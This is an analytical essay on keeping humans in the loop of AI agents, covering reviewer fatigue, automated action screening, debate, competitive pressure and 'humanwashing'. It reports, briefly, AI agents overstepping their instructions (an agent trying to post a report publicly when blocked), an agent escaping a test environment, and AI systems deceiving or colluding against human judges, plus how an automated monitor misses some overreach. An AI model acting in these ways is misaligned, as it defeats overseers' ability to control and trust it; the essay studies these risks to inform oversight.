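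Turan assumed how the reviewer tires instead of measuring it, and says that the result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety, but not how much review it would take for that to happen with real people. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh, so Turan's simulated reviewer probably starts out more accurate than a real one would.

Checking too rarely also wastes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied people who supervised agents on tasks with many steps. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the user must find the mistake and the agent must redo nearly everything. If the user checks after step 10, the agent redoes only steps 3 to 10. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In a trial with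 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Nobody in the study wanted to check every step, which they found inconvenient. One participant in an earlier stage said, "I'd rather do it myself." However, the model places checks to save time, so it may not put one before an action that is quick to perform but impossible to reverse.

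### What each remedy gives up

A person who approves plans instead of actions reviews the agent's work at the stage where Anthropic's users seem more attentive, but gives up control over what the agent does when the plan fails. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped it, but a user who had approved only a plan to share the report couldn't have. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. They also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. This makes related actions easier to judge, but the review comes too late to prevent irreversible ones.

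Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions saves attention for the decisions that need it most. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. But then no one reviews small actions that add up to a large one, such as an order split into three deliveries. People also have to agree on which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. A person who gets fewer requests also knows less about what the agent has been doing, so they need longer to judge each one properly.

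Automated screening reduces the workload most. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that flags suspicious actions and a slower check that reasons about them. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer alternative. The system asks a person to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

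The check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, the 880,000 assumed steps in the Navier–Stokes project would produce about 3,500 false alarms. If each took three minutes to review, two reviewers at a time could handle them, instead of 500.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the actions the check lets through. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user would have known they hadn't, but never saw the request. The check also runs on a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots. Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on the check.

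Limits set in advance need no attention at the time of the action, but the person who sets them has to decide before seeing the case. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. This group also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who approved every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

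A system could instead infer the rules from what a person usually approves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against this after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. How closely people examined a request depended partly on time pressure and on how much they trusted the agent. A run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, and a rule inferred from those approvals could turn decisions made while tired into standing permissions.

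Rotating reviewers and enforcing breaks can counter fatigue, but each handover takes time and loses context. If reviewers work for half an hour, Bainbridge's limit for watching a quiet display, and need 15 minutes to catch up first, every 30 minutes of review takes 45 minutes of staff time. Reviewing the Navier–Stokes agents would then take 750 people instead of 500. Rotation also can't make reviewers better than they are when fresh. If Anthropic's testers are typical, it would at best raise the share of dangerous commands they stop from 5% to about 17%.

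Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. This gives reviewers something to find, but it also creates records that an employer could use to monitor or punish staff. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

To preserve their skill, people have to keep doing the work by hand or on a simulator, which takes some of the time automation was meant to save. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. If the hospital group's forecasts were almost always right, its pharmacists would need regular practice at forecasting demand themselves to recognise the month when the system was wrong.

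## Better AI and competition as pressures to remove the human

Even with plenty of well-rested reviewers, two pressures would push people out of the loop. AI systems may propose things that people can't judge, and companies that wait for human approval may lose business to companies that don't.

### When checking is easier than producing

A person can often check an answer they could never have found. Suppose the hospital group must choose which of its 30 pharmacists will work on New Year's Day, under a list of rules about skills, rest and holidays. There are just over a billion (2³⁰) possible rosters. If an AI system supplies one that works, a clerk can check it against the list in a few minutes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the abstract version of this case, in which an AI supplies an answer that meets a set of conditions and so proves that they can be met.

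This advantage exists only when the AI system produces a roster for the clerk to check. If it reports that no roster obeys all the rules, the clerk would have to trust the report or search for a roster that does obey them.

A computer-checked proof, like the one OpenAI's agents produced for the Navier–Stokes problem, is the easiest kind of AI output for people to check, because they only have to confirm that it proves the theorem they meant.

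Long-term plans are among the hardest AI decisions for a human to judge. Suppose an AI system advises the hospital group to close four pharmacies and buy all its antibiotics from one supplier for five years. Whether this is wise depends on the supplier's finances, the staff's reactions and infections that may not exist yet, so the pharmacies will have closed before anyone knows. People may also disagree about what counts as success. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks are described in subjective or fuzzy terms, and that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge an autonomous agent's full output directly.

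### Fast progress where answers are checkable

AI systems are improving quickly at tasks of the first kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

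At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If reviewing a task takes a tenth as long as a person would need to do it, a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to review. A year later, the longest tasks would take 27 hours to review.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Real work may also be much harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's.

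AI progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers.

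### A test of research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, a decision that has no automatic check. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

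Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the others did about as well as guessing. Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The gap between models and researchers may not last, since Fable 5's rate rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computing effort.

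People outperformed models, but the 77% figure overstates how well people judge, because Baig and colleagues left out the pairs that no researcher felt sure about. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The test also counts their preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

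### Yudkowsky's argument that people can't check decisive plans

If models do overtake people at such judgements, reviewing their plans will become harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people couldn't safely check the plans that would matter most. Yudkowsky was concerned with "pivotal" acts, which are large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that would kill everyone. The argument has four steps:

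- Nobody knows how to carry out such an act today.
- An AI's plan for one must therefore rely on things it has worked out about the world that people don't know.
- People can't use their own knowledge to foresee everything that such a plan would do.
- An AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive people, so a plan that looks safe may not be.

Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the 13th century. They could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they don't know.

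The third step fails for some outputs. The clerk can check a roster she couldn't have found because the list of rules covers everything that matters about it, but a plan that acts on the world has no such list. Still, someone from the 13th century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, and people can often judge a plan by its results when they can't judge it on paper. Yudkowsky answers that a failed pivotal act would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. The argument is therefore strong for vast, irreversible actions and much weaker for a hospital that can try a new ordering plan on one ward for a month.

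Yudkowsky also asks for more understanding than people usually require of one another. Patients agree to operations they don't fully understand because they have good reason to believe that the surgeon isn't hiding anything. If an AI system might be hiding something, partial understanding offers little protection, because the system could put the harm in the part that the reviewer doesn't follow.

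### Debate

AI systems might help people judge what other AI systems propose. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a person decides who has won. The person may have to settle only one small point. Suppose, for example, that the antibiotic forecast rests on 1,024 ward records.

1. The first system states the total number of patients in the records.
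2. The second system objects that the total is wrong.
3. The first system must give a total for each half of the records, and the two must add up to its original figure.
4. If the original figure was wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The second system picks a half to dispute.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 on the disputed half. After ten rounds one record is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the pharmacist telephones the ward to check it.

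If the second system objected without cause, the dispute ends at a correct record and the second system loses. The pharmacist checks one record instead of 1,024, but she depends on the second system to detect any error. If both systems use the same faulty admissions data, neither will object.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* explains that debate can certify the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include proving that no roster obeys all the rules, which the clerk couldn't confirm alone. The result applies when the debaters play well and the problem is exactly defined, which a five-year pharmacy plan isn't.

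*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a smaller benefit in five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judgements made with high confidence after the debate were more reliable. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over.

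When weaker AI models judged the debates, the effect on accuracy ranged from significant improvement to loss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more positive about AI judges, though it studies the narrower task of grading a stronger model's answers for use in training. It also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

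Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the human judge to an eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of lying. Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could work out the truth. The adults might also cooperate against the child. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to do this, for example by agreeing to share whatever they gain. Karnofsky suggests making such cooperation harder by using systems that differ from one another and rewarding the critics only for the flaws they find.

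### Amplification

Amplification gives the person more help instead of staging a contest:

1. A person divides a question that is too hard for them into easier parts.
2. AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new model to imitate what the person and the assistants did together.
4. The person uses copies of the new model as assistants on a harder question, and the process repeats.

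Karnofsky describes a similar team made up only of AI systems. A slow system considers hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, a fast one learns to imitate its choices, and others divide up the work and summarise it.

Jain and colleagues tested something like the second step when they gave fact-checkers an AI's evidence without its verdict, but they did not test whether the gain in accuracy would last through many rounds of training and imitation. The first step can also go wrong. In Shen and colleagues' AI teams, agents given narrow parts of a task tended to ignore ethical constraints that the manager had left out. Anthropic says overseeing smarter-than-human models has so far been mostly a theoretical subject, and warns that models may eventually write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

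### Two suppliers and a payoff table

Even if debate and amplification work, and reviewers understand everything they approve, employers may still want to remove the reviewers. The hospital group's buying agent asks two suppliers for quotes and prefers the one that answers first. At each supplier, a sales manager approves discounts before the AI sales agent offers them.

When both suppliers keep approvals, each earns $10 million a year. Dropping approvals saves $1 million in wages but lets through mistakes that cost the supplier $4 million. A supplier that drops them while its rival keeps them also takes $5 million of business from the rival. The table shows annual earnings in millions of dollars.

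| | Supplier B keeps approvals | Supplier B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A keeps approvals | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| Supplier A drops approvals | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps approvals, A earns more by dropping them (12 instead of 10). If B drops them, A still earns more by dropping them (7 instead of 5). B faces the same choice, so both drop approvals and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

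The suppliers face this dilemma only if mistakes cost between $1 million and $6 million. Competition then leads both to drop approvals, though both would be better off if they kept them. If mistakes cost less than the $1 million in wages, both suppliers do better without approvals. If mistakes cost more than $6 million, the wages plus the business at stake, neither supplier would drop approvals, whatever its rival did. Suppliers that compete for years might keep approvals for fear of retaliation, but only if each can tell whether the other's managers are really reviewing the discounts.

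AI developers face a similar choice. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

Waiting for a human holds up more work as AI speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this acceleration at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that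 METR found most informative.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to a whole society. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles one by one, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. This can happen without any AI system seizing control. Every replacement might even pass an approval gate, because each could make sense for the organisation making it.

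This differs from Shovelain and McKernon's worry about losing the empathy of people inside institutions, because even a ruthless government has to feed the workers it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Critch and Russell (2023), who write that automated companies may prefer to trade with each other because the deals go through faster. The hospital group puts this kind of pressure on its suppliers when its buying agent favours the quickest reply.

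*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025) for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs chip factories, electricity and investors, which all need a working economy. If AI badly disrupted the economy, it might slow its own development. That makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but an interruption in AI progress wouldn't necessarily return any decisions to people.

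### Ways to change the incentives

A common rule could require both suppliers to keep human approvals. They might welcome it, since each would earn $10 million instead of $7 million, but each would still gain $2 million by cheating. To deter cheating, the expected fine would have to exceed that gain. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be more than $20 million.

Liability can work without inspectors. Suppose the courts make a supplier without approvals pay another $3 million a year, on average, for harm to patients. A supplier that dropped approvals alone would then earn $9 million instead of the $10 million it would earn by keeping them. If its rival had already dropped them, it would earn $4 million by doing the same and $5 million by keeping them, so both suppliers would keep them. But liability doesn't require a human, so a supplier could replace its sales manager with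 an automated check if that prevented the harm more cheaply. Liability also has little effect when nobody can trace the harm, or when the damages are more than the company could pay.

Developers could also train limits into the AI, as Schulman proposed. If the training worked, a manager in a hurry couldn't remove them. But *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Yudkowsky thinks such limits also conflict with the pursuit of almost any goal, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve it. Karnofsky is more hopeful about limited AI but expects systems without limits to be more powerful eventually, so the limits would last only as long as developers remained cautious.

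On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and the British government each proposed broader agreements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

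The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
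- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The third aim would provide the inspectors that OpenAI's proposal lacks, if the countries with the leading developers agreed to it. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and that the White House is wary of any measure that could make American companies lose ground to Asian rivals. Governments can therefore face the same competitive pressure as the two suppliers.

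Neither proposal would require a human in the loop for individual decisions. The role of a person on the loop is to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, and OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies could accept both and still remove most of their approval gates.

### Roles that outlast their purpose

Rules that require a person can also last too long. Better AI might cut the yearly cost of each supplier's mistakes from $4 million to $0.5 million. If both suppliers then dropped approvals, each would earn $10.5 million a year (10 + 1 − 0.5) instead of $10 million. A rule that still required the sales managers' approval would cost each supplier $500,000 a year and make the hospital group wait longer for its antibiotics.

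The managers would have good reason to defend the rule, and Schulman fears that workers in many occupations would defend similar rules. The managers could easily list the errors they had caught, while nobody would see the treatments that arrived late or the cheaper medicines that never reached a patient. A legislature may decide that keeping the jobs justifies the harm to patients, but it should then defend the rule as job protection, not as a safeguard.

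One remedy is to give such rules an expiry date and renew them only if reviewers still prevent more harm than they cause. A regulator couldn't decide that from the suppliers' accounts alone, because the $0.5 million covers only what mistakes cost the suppliers, and a wrong delivery may do far greater harm to a patient.

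## The argument that a human in the loop reassures people

A promise that a person will check what an AI system does is partly meant to reassure people. A reviewer who no longer prevents any harm might still be worth keeping if people trust the system more because of her.

The argument from reassurance rests on three claims: human involvement makes people more comfortable with AI decisions, their comfort has value, and this value justifies a human in the loop even where the principle is hard to follow. Someone could accept that people feel better when an official signs a decision and still deny that a signature given without real review is worth having.

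### A little control over a forecast

Some of the best-known evidence comes from people who used forecasts rather than people affected by them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. Accurate predictions earned them up to $5. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

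The share of participants who chose to use the model's forecasts was 32% when they had to take them unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
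| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Reducing the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.33. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but not necessarily more of it. This wish for control may have little to do with machines, because in a supplementary experiment people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

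A pharmacist who can adjust an order by 2% may therefore be more willing to use the forecasting system. But the patients who need the antibiotic have no control over the order, so researchers who want to know whether the pharmacist's involvement reassures them have to ask people about decisions that someone else controls.

### Decisions that other people make

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They asked respondents for the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including detecting fake news, granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. The table shows the average answers, leaving out people who didn't know.

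| Who should decide | January–February 2022 | July–August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a person who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

About nine in ten answers in each survey included a person somewhere in the process. Acceptance of AI without human oversight varied greatly with the type of decision. Only about 3% of people accepted it for deciding to stop a patient's therapy, while around 40% accepted it for detecting fake news.

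The two surveys had different respondents, so they show how opinion changed but not why. They are also three years old and covered AI in general, not agents.

People who compare four options side by side may exaggerate differences that they would hardly notice in practice. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* by showing each of 223 people only one arrangement. In the scenario, a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system assessed a property and the owner automatically received a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant assessed its output and decided whether to send the letter.

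Participants who read about the civil servant rated the decision-maker as more able, more benevolent and, in an exploratory analysis, more principled. In another exploratory analysis, perceived fairness was 1.25 points higher with the civil servant on a seven-point scale. Average benevolence, on a scale from −3 to 3, was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, so people still didn't think the process was kind. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that benevolence ratings stayed low partly because nobody can switch to another city government, and partly because a warning may have seemed harsh whoever sent it.

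No version of the experiment had civil servants working without AI. According to Yurrita and colleagues, most earlier studies that compared people alone with AI alone found that people seemed fairer.

The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports a study of permit applications in which human input increased acceptance of AI, but the technology's cost and accuracy seemed to influence people more. If so, a government with an accurate system might gain more trust by publishing its error rate than by adding a reviewer.

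### Presence or power

The civil servant in the holiday-rental story made the final decision. Two earlier experiments gave the person a smaller role. In one, a person supervised every decision the AI made, and in the other, only its low-confidence decisions. Neither experiment found a significant difference in perceived fairness between its arrangement and AI alone.

Yurrita and colleagues think their result may have been different because the civil servant had more power. They also measured people's reactions differently, which may be part of the explanation. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study, probably one of the same two, in which a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer but human oversight had no detectable effect.

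A direct comparison would be better evidence, and Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues attempted one in *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026). They asked 43 people to renew an identity card and apply for social housing at a simulated self-service kiosk. Each group's decisions came from AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human with AI advice. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could have detected only large differences. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement if it was meaningful and not just symbolic. They wanted a conversation before the decision, to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards if they needed to appeal.

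Swiss respondents showed a similar preference. In 2023, 66% favoured a person making the decision, with or without AI advice, compared with 26% who favoured an AI decision that a person checks.

None of these studies tested how people react to a reviewer who signs everything without reading it. The Swiss survey described someone who "should always check the decision", and the holiday-rental story described a civil servant who used their own judgement. The studies therefore measured how comfortable people are with a reviewer who does the job. An organisation whose reviewers don't check decisions can't cite these results unless it assumes that the public will never find out.

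### Why a person might reassure

A sense of control explains the results of Dietvorst and colleagues fairly well, but it applies mainly to people who use a system. A loan applicant has control only if they can influence whoever makes the decision.

**Having someone to appeal to** gives people that influence. Yurrita and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes. One said that with a human official, "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue". Eight of the 21 said that civil servants could correct the AI's mistakes. Self-interest may also play a part, since earlier research suggests that people prefer human decision-makers partly because they seem easier to sway.

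If people mainly want someone to appeal to, a reviewer they never meet may do little for them. The University of Kent says that students who ask for support may not be much reassured to know that a person was involved somewhere inside the university, but will be reassured by a person who can find and correct a mistake. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on the overseers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. On that view, a reviewer who hears from patients would be better at the job as well as more reassuring.

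**Familiarity** is harder to assess. In Switzerland, more people wanted AI kept out of decisions altogether in the second survey than in the first, even though 96% of respondents had by then heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. People have long experience of human officials and little of automated ones, so getting used to AI might be expected to reassure them, but it can also expose them to more mistakes, which can set off algorithm aversion.

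**Shared human standing** matters most when a person is being judged. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American experiment by Lee (2018) on decisions at work. Participants thought algorithms and human managers were about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. They thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine. Even for the routine tasks, they valued a human manager's authority and the chance of being recognised by one.

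One of the holiday-home owners wanted to talk to "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of". That wish supports keeping a human in the loop for hiring, benefits or punishment, but not for the hospital group's antibiotic orders, because nobody needs this kind of understanding from whoever places them. Patients might want a person to appeal to if the antibiotic ran out, but that person could work on the ward and wouldn't need to approve orders.

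These explanations may not hold everywhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises another review, of 58 studies, which found that nearly all the evidence on whether citizens think algorithms are fair came from Western democracies.

### What the comfort is worth

Comfort is useful if it persuades people to use a system that helps them. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who could adjust a model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. People often make a forecast worse by changing it, but here the gain from using the model outweighed any such loss. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more likely to choose an algorithm later.

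Reassurance could have a similar effect in the hospital group. Suppose nurses on each of 30 wards distrust the automatic orders, so they hide 20 vials of the antibiotic in a cupboard, where the vials expire. If the nurses stop hiding vials once a pharmacist approves the orders, her approval saves 600 vials, even if she never changes an order.

But the hidden vials were also a precaution. If the forecasts are poor and the pharmacist approves them without looking, the wards that trusted her will run out first. People who feel reassured take fewer precautions, which benefits them only if the system is sound and otherwise puts them at risk. A reviewer can make the system sound only by improving its decisions.

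Public consent matters even if people are wrong about whether human review makes decisions more accurate. Voters might reasonably accept slower or slightly less accurate benefit decisions because they want officials to make them. Consent matters most for public agencies, since people can't choose a different one. When so many people want a person involved, a government needs a good reason not to involve one. But people consent only to the kind of review they have in mind. If they imagine an official reading their file, they haven't agreed to a review in which the official has 20 seconds for each case.

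Human review could also give people time to adapt. While reviewers are in place, an agency can learn where its system fails, and the public can see whether it works. The Swiss surveys offer little support for the idea that acceptance grows with time, although 17 months is a short period and opinion may have changed since. This argument would also justify keeping a reviewer only temporarily, such as for two years while the agency publishes how often the reviewer was right to intervene.

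### Three kinds of promise

Suppose the hospital group tells patients that a pharmacist checks every order. If she has the admissions records, the time to read them and the authority to change the quantity, the group is keeping its promise. The check may then already be worth having, and the patients' comfort is an extra benefit.

If the pharmacist has to clear 300 orders before lunch and approves them all, the hospital group keeps its promise only in form. If the group switches to AI purchasing agents that revise thousands of small orders every minute, it can't keep the promise at all, however many pharmacists it hires.

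The principle depends on reassurance only in these two situations. If the pharmacist adds nothing to the decision, the comfort she provides has to justify her place in the loop, and that comfort rests on a false belief about what she does.

### Green's argument about false security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that promises of human oversight fail to do good and also do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

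Most research suggests that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The argument is that the promise of a check still makes flawed systems look safe enough to use, and that it shifts the blame for any harm from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who operate it, who are said to be in the "moral crumple zone".

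Green's main legal example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required warnings to accompany them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

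Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, courts have no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, the worries about errors and bias are as serious as before. Judges who override such scores also often do so in harsher or racially biased ways.

Organisations can also promote or use an algorithm, then cite the promise of human oversight to deflect criticism of it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff must review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The three companies behind the technology also blamed the people who used it.

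The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green acknowledges one exception, the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who overrode many faulty risk scores. Green also argues that if a court would not allow a score without human oversight, there is little evidence for allowing it with oversight. That argument holds only if the reviewer is ineffective. The pharmacist who cut a weak system's error rate from 20% to 12.4% could make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable.

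The point about false security is harder to answer. In cases like Detroit, officials have defended a system by pointing to the people who use it, though these cases can't show how many agencies would have rejected a system if they hadn't been able to promise a human check.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. If the algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent overrides, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove human overseers or ban all algorithms.

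### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar charge about the phrase "human in the loop". Just as greenwashing presents a product as better for the environment than it is, humanwashing uses talk of human involvement to make an AI system look good while leaving out its drawbacks.

They think the word "loop" adds to the reassurance because it has two meanings. In an engineer's loop, information leads to action. When a friend promises to "keep you in the loop", you expect to hear the news but not to act on it. A company can merely keep someone informed and let customers assume that person also acts on the information.

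A company that adds a nominal reviewer may avoid the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. The person affected may then lose rights because of a reviewer who does nothing for them.

Wilson and colleagues suggest questions to ask whenever someone claims to have a human in the loop:

- Does the person help to train the system, or take part in its decisions?
- If they take part in decisions, what effect do they have, or what effect does someone claim they have?
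- What evidence is there of that effect?

If the person has no evident effect on decisions, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing.

That last test is a little too strict. A reviewer whose job is to stop a rare disaster may be worth having even after years without any visible effect. The company could test such a reviewer with a planted error or a drill. A reviewer might also be there to listen to people or explain decisions to them, which wouldn't show up in the decisions themselves. The company should then say that this is the reviewer's job and not imply that the reviewer is there to catch mistakes.

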